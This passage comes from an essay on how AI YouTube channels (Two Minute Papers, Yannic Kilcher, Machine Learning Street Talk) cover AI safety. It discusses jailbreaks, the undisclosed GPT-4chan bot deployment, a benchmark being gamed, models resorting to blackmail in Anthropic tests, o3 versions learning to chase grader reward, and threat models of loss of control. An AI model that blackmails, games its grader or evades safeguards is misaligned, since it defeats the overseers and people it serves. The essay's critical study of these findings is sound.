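Zsolnai-Fehér reports that capping roughly halves successful jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) with almost no loss of performance. That is useful, but attackers can try again. If the success rate fell from 40 percent per attempt to 20, and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five tries would fall from about 92 percent to 67.

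The host of Two Minute Papers chose the word "insane" for his title, while Anthropic writes about models drifting "toward another character". He enjoys the odd names that drifting models give themselves, such as "the void". But he also explains the real danger that a model trying too hard to comfort someone in distress may end up agreeing with harmful thoughts. According to Video Highlight's *Anthropic Found Out Why AIs Go Insane*, he complains that findings like this get less attention than benchmark scores. His enthusiasm brought this safety research to people who might never have clicked on a safety explainer.

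### Sponsors and independence

Many of Zsolnai-Fehér's sponsors sell services to people who build or use AI. Weights & Biases, which makes tools for tracking machine learning experiments, sponsored the episodes on hide-and-seek and the robot hand. In both, he mentioned that OpenAI used the company's product. Lambda, which rents out computing power, sponsored several 2019 episodes and the one about drifting chatbots. He disclosed that Lambda had also taken part in the HoloGAN research. Other sponsors include the cloud company Linode and, for an episode on the image generator DALL-E 2, the AI video company Runway. At times his excitement carries over into the advertising, as when he told viewers to hold on to their papers because Lambda cost less than half as much as its rivals.

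He has rules to protect his independence. Summify's *We Just Turned Down Millions of Dollars. Here Is Why* covers a video of January 1, 2026, in which he says sponsors appear only at the end, can't write his lines and have no veto. He dropped one large technology company over its demands. He also refused to sell the channel to private equity investors because he feared they would want faster videos and more clicks. He makes the episodes alone, while his wife runs the business. His income still depends partly on companies that do well when people are excited about AI, but there is no sign that this changed what he said about any of the papers.

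### What enthusiasm gains and loses

Zsolnai-Fehér says his mission is to show "beautiful works that light a fire in people". A student who sees simulated cloth or a box-surfing seeker may want to know how it works, and he offers a free master's-level course on simulating light for those who want to learn more. He also covers papers that almost nobody else would. His videos give people who hear about AI mostly through lawsuits and accidents a fairer picture of researchers' daily work, and his viewers had less reason than most to be surprised by the progress since 2019.

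Two Minute Papers' enthusiasm does less to correct press coverage than it might seem, because journalists like these results too. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reported that the agents had found "creative solutions" that could transfer to the real world.

This enthusiasm may lead viewers to remember a failure of control as a funny clip. Nobody was hurt when a seeker rode a box, so laughing was reasonable. But the same kind of behavior becomes serious when an agent has access to real computers, as in the attacks that helped change the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. Zsolnai-Fehér could have prepared viewers for this in 2019, just as cheerfully, by asking where box surfing would be two more papers down the line.

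## Yannic Kilcher, GPT-4chan and the quarrel with AI ethics

Yannic Kilcher also presents new papers to a wide audience, but he spends much longer on each one than Zsolnai-Fehér does and argues with it. He had over 230,000 subscribers in November 2023, according to Super Data Science Podcast's *OpenAssistant* (2023). By then he was chief technology officer of DeepJudge, a Swiss company that makes search software for law firms. He has a PhD in AI from ETH Zurich and was an early co-host of Machine Learning Street Talk. Early in his doctorate he looked at every new machine learning paper on the train each morning, and he doubts anyone could still do that.

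His explanation of adversarial examples on the podcast is a good sample of his teaching. These are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to fool a model. Kilcher's example is a photo of an airplane with the very fine texture of fox fur added. A person still sees an airplane, but the network classifies the image as a fox. He draws on an MIT paper's argument that the network hasn't malfunctioned. That texture did go with foxes in the training photos, so the network was right to learn it, even though people would rather it had used the animal's shape. Kilcher says attacks like this will remain possible as long as models pick up patterns that people can't see. He presents this as a fact about vision, though it is a serious point about safety.

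### Jokes about safety measures

Kilcher is less patient when companies talk about safety themselves. In a December 2022 video he explains how OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF, and that people mostly rank answers because ranking is faster than writing them. He also points out that developers can't simply install a rule in a language model. They can train it on examples of refusals or put a separate filter around it, and he shows a series of tricks that get past both.

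Kilcher concludes that the effort is "so futile" and that OpenAI should let users decide what they want from the model. He says you just want to strangle ChatGPT when it lectures someone who asked how to get into a hotel pool after closing time. Many safety researchers would accept his evidence but conclude instead that a safeguard this weak needs replacing before models become more capable.

His main complaint is that companies are dishonest about why they keep models secret. He doesn't mind if a company does it to make money, but he objects when it cites safety as the reason and says it is "democratizing" AI. In another video from that period he attacks "responsible AI" licenses as stupid. These licenses forbid certain uses of a model that anyone can download. The argument over restricting models goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of spam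 and fake news, then released it later that year.

### The bots on /pol/

4chan is a message board where people post anonymously. Its "politically incorrect" section, /pol/, has a reputation for racism, antisemitism and conspiracy theories. In 2020, researchers published about 134.5 million posts from three and a half years of /pol/ to help others study the board. Kilcher took GPT-J, a free language model from a collective of independent researchers, and fine-tuned it by continuing its next-token training on these posts. He called the result GPT-4chan.

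Kilcher got the idea after Elon Musk claimed that Twitter had more bots than it admitted, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*. The fullest account of the case is Andrey Kurenkov's *Lessons from the GPT-4Chan Controversy*, in The Gradient (2022). Kurenkov read the text messages about the project on Kilcher's public chat server and found that the work took roughly three months. Kilcher had first planned a paper on whether the board's users could tell his bots from people. Kurenkov found no discussion of possible harm in those messages.

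Kilcher then had bots post the model's output on /pol/ without telling anyone. Users noticed that somebody in the Seychelles was posting in thread after thread, and some suspected a government agent or a whole team. Empty posts gave the bots away. Real users often post a picture with no text, so the model had learned to leave the text blank, but the bots couldn't attach pictures. Kilcher made some changes and ran the bots again.

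The bots posted about 15,000 times in one 24-hour period and over 30,000 times in all. The 24-hour figure is about a tenth of the board's usual daily traffic, which The Next Web put at around 150,000 posts. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) reports nine bots, while Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, reports ten, perhaps because the Seychelles bot ran alongside nine others. Analytics India Magazine's figure of 1,500 posts in 24 hours is probably a mistake, since its total matches the other reports.

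Kilcher announced the project in a video on June 3, 2022. He released the weights, the code to run the model and a website where anyone could try it, but withheld the code for the bots. A link that appeared to lead to the bots' unfiltered posts went to a Rick Astley song instead. Days later he tweeted that "AI Ethics people" were "just mad I Rick rolled them". People commenting on his Reddit announcement, *This is the worst AI ever*, were mostly amused.

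### Hugging Face and the letter

Kilcher had just deployed the model on people who didn't know it was a bot. He then put its weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In his notes there, he warned that the output would very likely be offensive and advised against deploying the model without strict limits.

Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, started the thread *Decision to Post* on the model's page. She could understand building and testing such a model, but asked why Kilcher had let it post 30,000 times unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, agreed and asked Hugging Face to restrict access. She suggested copying the access rules of medical databases, where researchers must describe their project and sign an agreement before they get the data.

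Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but at first he kept the model up because its page carried clear warnings and he thought researchers could learn from it. A few days after the release, the company rushed out a feature that limits who can download a model, and soon afterward blocked GPT-4chan altogether. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and copies were circulating elsewhere.

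In the thread *Conditions for availability*, Kilcher offered to accept warnings or registration if Hugging Face restored access to the model. Hugging Face decided to block the model indefinitely because it could find no license or access system that would restrict it to research. The company also acknowledged that Kilcher had contacted it a few weeks before the release and that it should have asked him to wait.

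On June 21 two Stanford professors, the computer scientist Percy Liang and the political scientist Rob Reich, circulated a statement condemning the deployment. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* reports 360 signatures by July 5. Kurenkov also signed. The statement objected to Kilcher's decision to post with the model while hiding that it was a bot, and said that his actions "deserve censure". It accepted that someone might have good reason to train a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it.

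### The argument over harm

Kilcher's critics objected to two separate acts, and his defense works better for one than for the other.

The bots' posts were an experiment on people who had not agreed to take part. Oakden-Rayner said that no ethics board would have approved it, that many of /pol/'s users are teenagers, and that sites like 4chan are known to radicalize people. The statement mentioned that people had linked /pol/ to the racist mass shooting in Buffalo a month earlier. Kilcher replied to Vice that he wasn't an academic, and that this was "a prank and light-hearted trolling". His not being an academic explains why no board reviewed the plan, but the reasons for review apply equally to a YouTuber. Ethics boards approve some studies that deceive people, after someone independent has weighed the risk, but Kilcher weighed the risk of his own video himself.

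He also said that nobody on 4chan was "even a bit hurt", because users of /pol/ expect both bots and vile language. He may be right that most readers didn't care, but the lack of a documented victim is weak evidence, because nobody would have been able to tell if a few thousand extra posts had hardened somebody's views. The critics' evidence was also weak. Cramer tried the model four times with harmless text, got something offensive three times, and estimated that perhaps 20,000 of the 30,000 posts were toxic. With only four trials, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all.

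The other act was releasing the weights. Kilcher asked Oakden-Rayner to name a concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible but GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words did not. He added that the model was hard to steer and therefore useless for a targeted campaign. His question was fair, because a release adds little danger if the same thing is already freely available, and people still ask it about open models.

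Kurenkov answered that GPT-4chan saved abusers the work of training such a model themselves. The posts and GPT-J were already public, but turning them into a working model takes skill and computing time that many would-be harassers lack. Arthur Holland Michel, a writer on AI for the Red Cross, asked readers of Vice to imagine a hundred people coordinating their use of a tool that had let one man post 30,000 comments in a few days. Kurenkov compared Kilcher's demand for proof to releasing a malware kit and pointing out a few days later that it hadn't hurt anyone yet.

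The critics were probably right that releasing the weights made abuse somewhat easier, though Kilcher was probably right that the difference was small. He could have made it smaller with almost no extra effort by asking researchers to contact him for the weights, as he was already doing for the bots' logs.

The clearest injury in the whole affair came from people. After criticizing Kilcher, Oakden-Rayner received a stream of transphobic abuse, which he condemned.

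Some critics of the project also objected to the statement. Dustin Tran, a researcher at Google Brain, opposed the unrestricted release but said that a collective letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, notes that the signatories mostly came from universities and technology companies, and asks whether they could speak for an "AI community" that now includes anyone with a computer and some free tools. She also asks how far responsibility extends, since Kilcher relied on other people's dataset, model and hosting.

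Tran has a point about proportion. Hundreds of people, from students to well-known professors, condemned one man, and their statement included no rule for later cases. But the people who published the dataset had not posted anything on 4chan, so it was reasonable to single out Kilcher, who had.

### Why a hateful model scored well on truthfulness

Kilcher's most surprising claim was that GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-3. He based it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. For example, a model might be asked what happens to people who swallow watermelon seeds. In the multiple-choice version, the option to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer.

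Larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones on this test, because a model that predicts human text well has also learned people's false beliefs. GPT-4chan scored 22.5 percent, just below the 22.6 percent expected from random guessing, and GPT-J and GPT-3 scored lower still. An Anthropic model of the time scored 31 percent.

Kurenkov thinks the most likely explanation is that fine-tuning made the model forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly. Let *a* be the original model's score, *r* the score from guessing, and *f* the share of questions on which its answers have become random. Then

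new score = (1 − *f*)*a* + *f r*

If *a* is 20 percent, scrambling half the answers, which removes information, raises the model's score to 21.3 percent, and scrambling all of them raises it to 22.6 percent. Kurenkov points out that training GPT-J on random strings should raise the score even more.

GPT-4chan also beat the other models when it had to write its own answers. But the benchmark counts an answer as truthful if it avoids stating anything false, so refusals and irrelevant remarks pass. An unrelated insult in reply to a question about watermelon seeds can count as truthful, much as the empty list in Zsolnai-Fehér's video counted as sorted. The grader was a language model trained on answers that looked nothing like 4chan posts, so its scores here are even less reliable.

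In the video, Kilcher announced that training on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model". He later said he had meant to expose a flaw in the benchmark. Kurenkov found no place where Kilcher had presented the result that way, while Mellor reports that Kilcher admitted the benchmark's shortcomings. Vee regards the finding as a legitimate contribution to research, and it is a useful warning against reading a higher score as more honesty. Still, a table of scores would have made the point without any bots. The misreading also contributed to the decision to leave the model online, since Delangue gave the TruthfulQA result as one of his reasons.

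### Kilcher on existential risk

The two sides were arguing over insults that people could read that same week, not over existential risk, and nobody thought GPT-4chan might escape human control. People with opposite views on existential risk signed the statement. Yoshua Bengio later became one of the most prominent scientists to warn of extinction, and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, became known for forecasts in which people lose control of AI. Arvind Narayanan and Alex Hanna, who also signed, are well-known critics of such warnings.

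When Krohn asked about alignment in the November 2023 podcast, Kilcher said he was "a big fan" of the kind that makes an assistant understand what you want. He said he didn't know how to engage with the kind meant to stop AI from destroying humanity, because the conversation turned to philosophy "after half a sentence".

He was more definite about motives, saying that companies like OpenAI were "banging the doom drum" to get regulations that would hold back their competitors, and that many commentators did it for attention and clicks. Some may well have had these motives, but a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. He could be suspected of seeking attention too, since his GPT-4chan video soon had 143,000 views, making it his fifth most popular, though he didn't run ads on it.

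Krohn also raised the argument that if AI becomes really dangerous, companies that keep their models private can at least control who uses them. Kilcher replied that the owners would then control everyone else, and that history has nearly always favored openness. He is right to worry about concentrated power, but open release is hard to undo. Hugging Face could stop hosting his GPT-4chan, but it couldn't get the copies back. That matters little for a model that writes insults, but it would be a serious problem if a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

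Kilcher, who did not use the next-word argument, said that a perfect predictor of the next token would be close to human intelligence, and perhaps beyond it on some tasks, but that he had "no idea" whether real models would get there. When a listener asked how to prepare a model for rare, unexpected failures, he answered, "you really can't." He explained that developers can train away only the failures they can name, and that chatbot users can always click to get another answer. Getting another answer does not help if an agent has already deleted the user's files. He was speaking three years ago, when few people let models act on their own, so his answers are a poor guide to what he thinks of the risk in 2026.

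### Release norms after GPT-4chan

The case had its clearest effect on Hugging Face, which was already working on access controls but released them early because of GPT-4chan. The company's notice on the model's page, *Access to this model has been disabled*, classifies using the model to generate hate speech, spam or harassment on sites that ban bots as misuse. The case also became a standard example. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 259* lists it under exposure to toxic content, and JURIST's *GPT-4chan and the Rule of Law* (2025) used it three years later to discuss the legal problems of chatbots.

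There is less sign that it changed what developers in general consider acceptable. The AI companies Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published recommended practices for deploying language models that same month, but Brookings noted that these were far from binding. Some of the people who had earlier urged caution have since had doubts. In 2024 Jack Clark, who had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, warned against using "imagined future risks" to justify present policy, in a passage that Willison quotes. Clark still wanted governments to monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

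Others in machine learning continued to work with Kilcher after the dispute. In 2023 he helped lead OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. He called himself "mostly the noisemaker" and said the project's most lasting product was its data, which volunteers had written so that anyone could train a model to be a helpful assistant. Hugging Face sponsored the project, and Lewis Tunstall, who had spoken for the company during the GPT-4chan dispute, contributed to it.

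Someone has since released two more models trained on 4chan posts, the larger with 24 billion parameters. The announcement, *GPT4chan Series Release*, recommends 4chan as a source of "coherent replies and nice topics". This time the training data excluded /pol/, and the models were posted on Hugging Face.

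## How Machine Learning Street Talk airs technical doubts about existential risk

Tim Scarfe runs Machine Learning Street Talk, an interview show about AI, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. He has spent many hours talking to people who fear that AI will destroy humanity, though his former co-host, Yannic Kilcher, said he didn't know how to engage with them. Keith Duggar, who has a doctorate from MIT, regularly joins Scarfe or does an interview himself. Scarfe's favorite thesis is that language models can perform well without being competent, and he raises it with guests as varied as chip designers and puzzle solvers.

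Most episodes last between one and two hours. The longest of the past two years is a November 2024 conversation between Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, and the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram. Machine Learning Street Talk lists it at four hours and 18 minutes. Arguments about AI risk often depend on what a speaker means by "intelligence" or "goal", and clarifying that can take an hour. A short explainer only has time to use one meaning. Scarfe also publishes chapter lists, references and often transcripts, so listeners can check what a guest relied on.

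In its early days, Machine Learning Street Talk promised to be "unabashedly technical and non-commercial". It is still technical, but it now has sponsors, including Google and the Zurich research lab Tufa Labs, whose staff have also been guests. Scarfe usually discloses such ties. For example, he made a 2026 episode about AI's hidden goals in partnership with the safety organization Apollo Research and noted that he kept editorial control.

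### Connor Leahy and his opponents

Robert Miles appeared on the show in May 2023, in an episode subtitled "There is a good chance this kills everyone" (Machine Learning Street Talk's *ROBERT MILES* (2023)). In later debates, Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, usually argued the case for worry.

In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy on AI risk* (2023), Leahy debated Bach, a cognitive scientist who thinks general intelligence comes from civilization and that no human has much of it alone. Bach thought AI might spread into everything, including human minds and bodies, and could live in harmony with people if the two shared a purpose. He considered global regulation unrealistic. He doubted that anyone could write down "human values" for an AI to follow, since individuals determine their own.

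Leahy replied that people who disagree about some values may still share enough priorities to guide an AI, and that regulation was worth trying because the default outcome was bad. He accepted that progress in AI has limits, but expected humanity to be in danger well before AI reached them.

Leahy also debated Joseph Jacks, who invests in open-source software companies, and the hacker George Hotz. His longest debate was with Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement to speed up technological progress, under the name Beff Jezos. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), they first debated whether society should ban any technology at all. They discussed leaded gasoline, dangerous aliens and a hypothetical way to destroy the universe before turning to AI after about an hour.

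That order made sense, because if Verdon wouldn't ban anything, he wouldn't agree to restrict language models, whatever the facts about them. Much of their disagreement was about markets, institutions and how much risk a society should accept, so better evidence about AI would not have settled it.

In the notes to *Connor Leahy*, a bonus interview from the day of the Verdon debate, the hosts of Machine Learning Street Talk say that they seek "diverse views on the channel" and that the video doesn't endorse e/acc or the idea of existential risk from AI agents.

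### The Munk Debate and its vote

Scarfe had already taken a position the year before. On June 22, 2023, the Canadian series Munk Debates held a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell.

Scarfe reviewed the arguments with David Foster, who wrote a textbook on generative deep learning. According to the channel's summary, they faulted Tegmark for not credibly explaining how AI would cause extinction, and saw no evidence for Bengio's claim that machines would come to want to preserve themselves. They strongly agreed with Mitchell that such scenarios were speculation, and thought AI still lacked a body, emotions and common sense. But they also criticized LeCun for not explaining what current systems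 lacked or why nobody should fear superintelligence soon.

In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023), a blogger who openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark compared the four speakers' positions. The two skeptics disagreed with each other: LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible but that people would keep it under control, while Mitchell expected AI to remain below human level for a long time. Evidence of rapid progress therefore counts against Mitchell's argument but not LeCun's.

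The audience's vote is weak evidence of who argued better. Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience agreed that AI was an existential threat, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting system then failed, so the organizers asked for the second vote by email. They first reported that 61 percent agreed, but the final tally was 64 percent, so LeCun and Mitchell won by three points.

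The drop from 67 to 64 percent could have happened because some voters didn't answer the email after the debate. Suppose 1,000 people voted beforehand and 670 of them agreed. If nobody changed their mind but 83 of those 670 didn't answer, agreement among the rest would be 587 out of 917, or 64 percent. Either way, nearly two-thirds of those who voted after the debate still thought AI was an existential threat.

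### What language models might lack

Many guests share Mitchell's doubts about what AI can do. They argue that an AI could take control from people only if it could reason through situations unlike any in its training, and that language models can't do this because they store and recombine patterns from their training text. They conclude that making language models bigger won't enable them to take control.

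David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, told Scarfe in 2025 that intelligence means doing more with less, whereas language models do less with more. François Chollet, a regular guest, has a formal version of this idea. In simplified form:

intelligence ≈ difficulty of the new tasks learned / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to measure it. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In March 2025 he launched a second set, ARC-AGI-2, on the show. At least two people had solved each puzzle, while the best language models scored close to zero. Six months later Jeremy Berman appeared on the show after scoring 29.4 percent on it. His system used language models to write descriptions of the rule in plain English and kept improving the best ones.

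The designers had chosen the puzzles because the leading models failed them, so a low score at launch was guaranteed. The score showed that there was a gap, but not how long it would last.

Chollet's measure is also a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A model that needed a million times as much practice as a human hacker would score very badly, but could still break into a bank's computer systems.

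Kenneth Stanley and Akarsh Kumar appeared on the show in July 2025 and gave a different reason for doubt. They compared networks that had arrived at the same picture of a skull in different ways. Some came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which people repeatedly chose the pictures they found interesting and the software bred variations. In one of these networks, a single adjustment could open and close the skull's mouth, although nobody had trained it to do that. Networks trained by gradient descent to copy the finished picture produced an equally good image, but their internal structure was what the show's notes call "total spaghetti". Stanley and Kumar suspect that large models are disorganized in the same way, which would limit their creativity.

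The examples are tiny networks that each draw one picture, so the results may not carry over to language models. The finding that most neurons in some language models have one main job also fits poorly with the idea that the networks are completely tangled inside, though a network could have such neurons and still combine them badly.

David Rein of METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, gave the best reply in May 2026. He pointed out that models don't have to do the right thing for the right reasons. If a model can carry out a cyberattack, the attack does the same harm whether or not the model really understood computers. His colleague Beth Barnes added that AI could be overhyped now and still be a big deal later.

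### How the doubts fared in 2026

Events in 2026 weakened the claim that language models can only recombine what they have seen. On August 10, the show released an interview in which the physicist Matthieu Wyart explained where current systems fall short of genuine scientific invention. On September 21, it released *Why Scaling Prediction Cannot Create Intelligence*, with Alexander Mattick. Two weeks later, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results produced by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

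Cristopher Moore, who co-wrote a textbook on the theory of computation, had been a guest the year before, in an episode called *The Day AI Solves My Puzzles Is The Day I Worry*. The New York Times has since reported, in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026), that OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption in Moore's field that solving a standard kind of logic problem takes exponentially long.

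*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the blogger djbinder, found no support for the skeptical view that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which takes more searching than insight. Among the 300 most-discussed open problems in mathematics, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI had helped to settle 32 of the top 100 problems within six months.

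METR's measurements test a different doubt, that models lose their way on long tasks. Its researchers time skilled people on each task, then fit a curve to a model's success rate. One way to write the curve is:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)*ᵏ*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. With *k* = 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed on 90 percent of three-hour tasks and on 25 percent of 81-hour tasks.

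Some of the doubts remain. METR measured the 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software, and a computer can check a formal proof. Scarfe, Barnes and Rein discussed METR's finding that about half of the code changes that passed automated tests were not good enough for a project to accept. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan still see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones.

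Krakauer's complaint about efficiency also still holds, since nobody thinks these models learned mathematics from a few examples. And Mattick can point out that developers train their best models with a lot of reinforcement learning, so the proofs don't refute a claim about prediction alone. But these are now claims about how AI works or where it is unreliable, and they no longer give much reason to think AI can't do original work.

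Scarfe followed the news closely. On September 30 he released an interview with Leo de Moura, creator of the proof-checking language Lean, about who will check proofs that no human can read. The October 26 episode, with the journalist Kevin Hartnett, is called *Mathematics Just Changed Forever*.

### Bodies and civilizations

Other guests think intelligence needs more than a better model. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argued in January 2026 that human thinking is closely tied to our senses, movements and biology, and that a model without a body may not be able to understand anything. Michael I. Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher, told Scarfe that intelligence is collective and that "artificial general intelligence" is mostly a PR term. If they are right, and Bach is right about civilization, a single machine in a data center seems unlikely to become far more intelligent than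 humanity.

The Oxford professor Christopher Summerfield made the strongest case that AI doesn't need a body to learn about the world. In June 2025 he argued that language models had learned what the world is like from text alone, which many scientists had thought impossible. They have learned a great deal about cats without seeing one. People also learn about things they cannot sense directly, such as neutrinos.

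Bach's point about civilization may well be true, but it isn't very reassuring. A language model starts with much of what civilization has written down, and its developers can run thousands of copies that divide up the work. Bach himself was uncertain how things would turn out and didn't claim that AI was safe.

The proofs of 2026 required no physical work, so they provide little evidence about whether AI could run a factory or repair a power line. Physical ability matters for existential risk because an AI that got rid of people would need something else to keep its computers running. It matters much less for loss of control, since an AI could pay or persuade people to act for it.

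### From capable AI to extinction

Scarfe and Foster argued against Tegmark that a claim about extinction needs extraordinary evidence, and that nobody had described a credible way for extinction to happen. They thought the claim shouldn't justify restrictions on research until someone did. Their objection doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes.

When Leahy returned in March 2025 with his colleague Gabriel Alfour, they argued that a sufficiently advanced AI could dominate people as people dominate less intelligent species. On this view, asking exactly how this would happen is a mistake, because chimpanzees could not have predicted rifles. The analogy's weakness is that it assumes both a very large gap in ability and an AI that would use its advantage against us.

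Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was more specific in August 2025. He described humans gradually losing control, and a runaway process in which AI speeds up AI research. He also warned that a country racing to build superintelligence would alarm its rivals, who might poison its training data or attack its power plants. He and his co-authors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hope it will deter such a race. These mechanisms are credible, but they lead to sabotage, war or loss of control, and extinction would require further steps.

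The criticism of Bengio has held up worst. In 2023 there was little sign of AI systems trying to preserve themselves, but in October 2025 the show discussed Anthropic's experiments in which leading models, given a goal and access to company information, resorted to blackmail without anyone suggesting it. The researchers designed the situation to test for this, so the experiments don't show how often a model would do it in ordinary use.

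The Apollo Research episode of July 2026 covered subtler evidence. Apollo's researchers worked with OpenAI to study versions of the model o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader would reward, so training had made the model more inclined to seek a high score.

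None of this is the full account that Scarfe and Foster asked for. But they asked for evidence from existing systems about systems that hadn't been built yet, and by that standard Mitchell's forecast that AI would stay below human level for a long time was also speculation.

### Probabilities of doom

In the Machine Learning Street Talk episode *Sayash Kapoor*, recorded at a machine learning conference in July 2024, Scarfe asked how seriously governments should take existential risk when researchers disagree so much. Kapoor had just published an essay with Narayanan arguing that estimates of this risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down, but there are no past cases of human extinction caused by AI, and no accepted theory predicts one. Forecasters' estimates are therefore personal judgments expressed as numbers.

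The Munk Debate supports Kapoor on this point. Tegmark put the risk above 10 percent, while LeCun compared it to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. The two figures differ by a factor of at least ten million. Von Wendt first listed Bengio's estimate as 10 to 50 percent. Bengio corrected him in the comments: the figure was the probability of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

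A simple rule for policy shows why this matters. A precaution is worth taking if

probability of disaster × loss > cost of the precaution

A precaution that costs a thousandth of what would be lost is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 0.1 percent. Tegmark's estimate is far above that and LeCun's is far below it, so governments cannot use this rule until they decide whom to believe.

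The best reply, included in the show's notes, is that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act. Kapoor counters that governments don't spend much on preparing for an alien invasion, although they can't rule one out. The comparison is weaker than it was, because AI models have resorted to blackmail in published experiments, and there is no similar evidence about aliens. The lack of a reliable estimate is also no reason to treat the risk as zero. Governments can start with precautions that are cheap enough to be worthwhile on most estimates, such as testing models before release.

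Forecasts about capabilities have a firmer basis because people can check them. On the show in June 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo gave 2028 as his median date for AGI, based largely on growth in computing power. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, replied that AI still hadn't solved problems he had described in a 2001 book and couldn't even play chess reliably. Kokotajlo returned in September 2026 with Thomas Larsen to discuss their report *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview Kokotajlo gave elsewhere, describe the plan as roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development to allow time for solving alignment. His median date for AI fully automating AI research is still the end of 2028. He also says that people who predict deep learning is about to stall have a terrible track record.

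So far, AI has improved at a pace closer to Kokotajlo's predictions than to Marcus's, but this doesn't address Kapoor's argument. Anyone who thought the risk was low because AI was weak should now think it is higher, though how much higher is still a matter of judgment.

### Who gets invited

Machine Learning Street Talk released 50 episodes with notes from March 22, 2025 to August 10, 2026. Six of them, totaling ten hours, are mainly about the dangers of AI or research into those dangers. The notes for at least 15 others present the view that current AI lacks something that real intelligence or understanding requires. Some cases are borderline, but across all 50 episodes, listeners will hear that AI is missing something much more often than that it is dangerous.

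By contrast, most guests in the episodes about AI danger are worried about it, so the show does not shut such people out. The longer list from Machine Learning Street Talk covers 100 episodes from October 2024 to early November 2026. About ten have danger as their main subject, judging by titles where there are no notes. Of their 16 different guests, 13 warn about the dangers or work on reducing them. The other three are Wolfram, Marcus and the interpretability researcher Nora Belrose, though Marcus doubts the timeline more than the need for caution.

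The show's framing somewhat favors the skeptics. In its notes, it calls the neuroscientist Jeff Beck's stance on AI risk "refreshingly grounded" and "without Skynet fears". Beck worries that people will turn into couch potatoes who merely approve or reject what AI produces. Krakauer and the educator Jeremy Howard have raised similar fears on the show, and Andrej Karpathy shares Beck's worry. In the notes to an interview with Brad Carson, a former congressman who campaigns for AI regulation, the show mentions that his group's funding comes from donors aligned with effective altruism, a movement that pays for much of the research on AI risk.

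But Duggar also pressed Carson on a danger that doesn't require superintelligence. Suppose military software gives someone a score of 0.73 for being a combatant, and a strike follows. The software will sometimes be wrong, nobody can court-martial it, and even interpretability researchers can't say why it picked that person.

The hosts promise to cover AI "with the hype surgically removed", but their own notes sometimes contain hype. They advertised the debate between Kokotajlo, Marcus and Hendrycks as "explosive" and promised to reveal the "shocking psychology" of the people building AI. The debates are much better than the advertising, because informed people on both sides make their case in full and answer objections. They also leave a public record, so anyone can check what Scarfe and Foster said in 2023 against what AI has done since.

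## How AI Explained reports risk with each model release

AI Explained mostly covers newly released models, while Machine Learning Street Talk gives people hours to argue about what AI might become. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president said the model could eventually be seen as the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AI Explained's host, Philip, published a video titled *GPT 6 Astra, so good even OpenAI are worried* the next day. The channel had 458,000 subscribers in November 2026, according to Summify's *AI Explained*.

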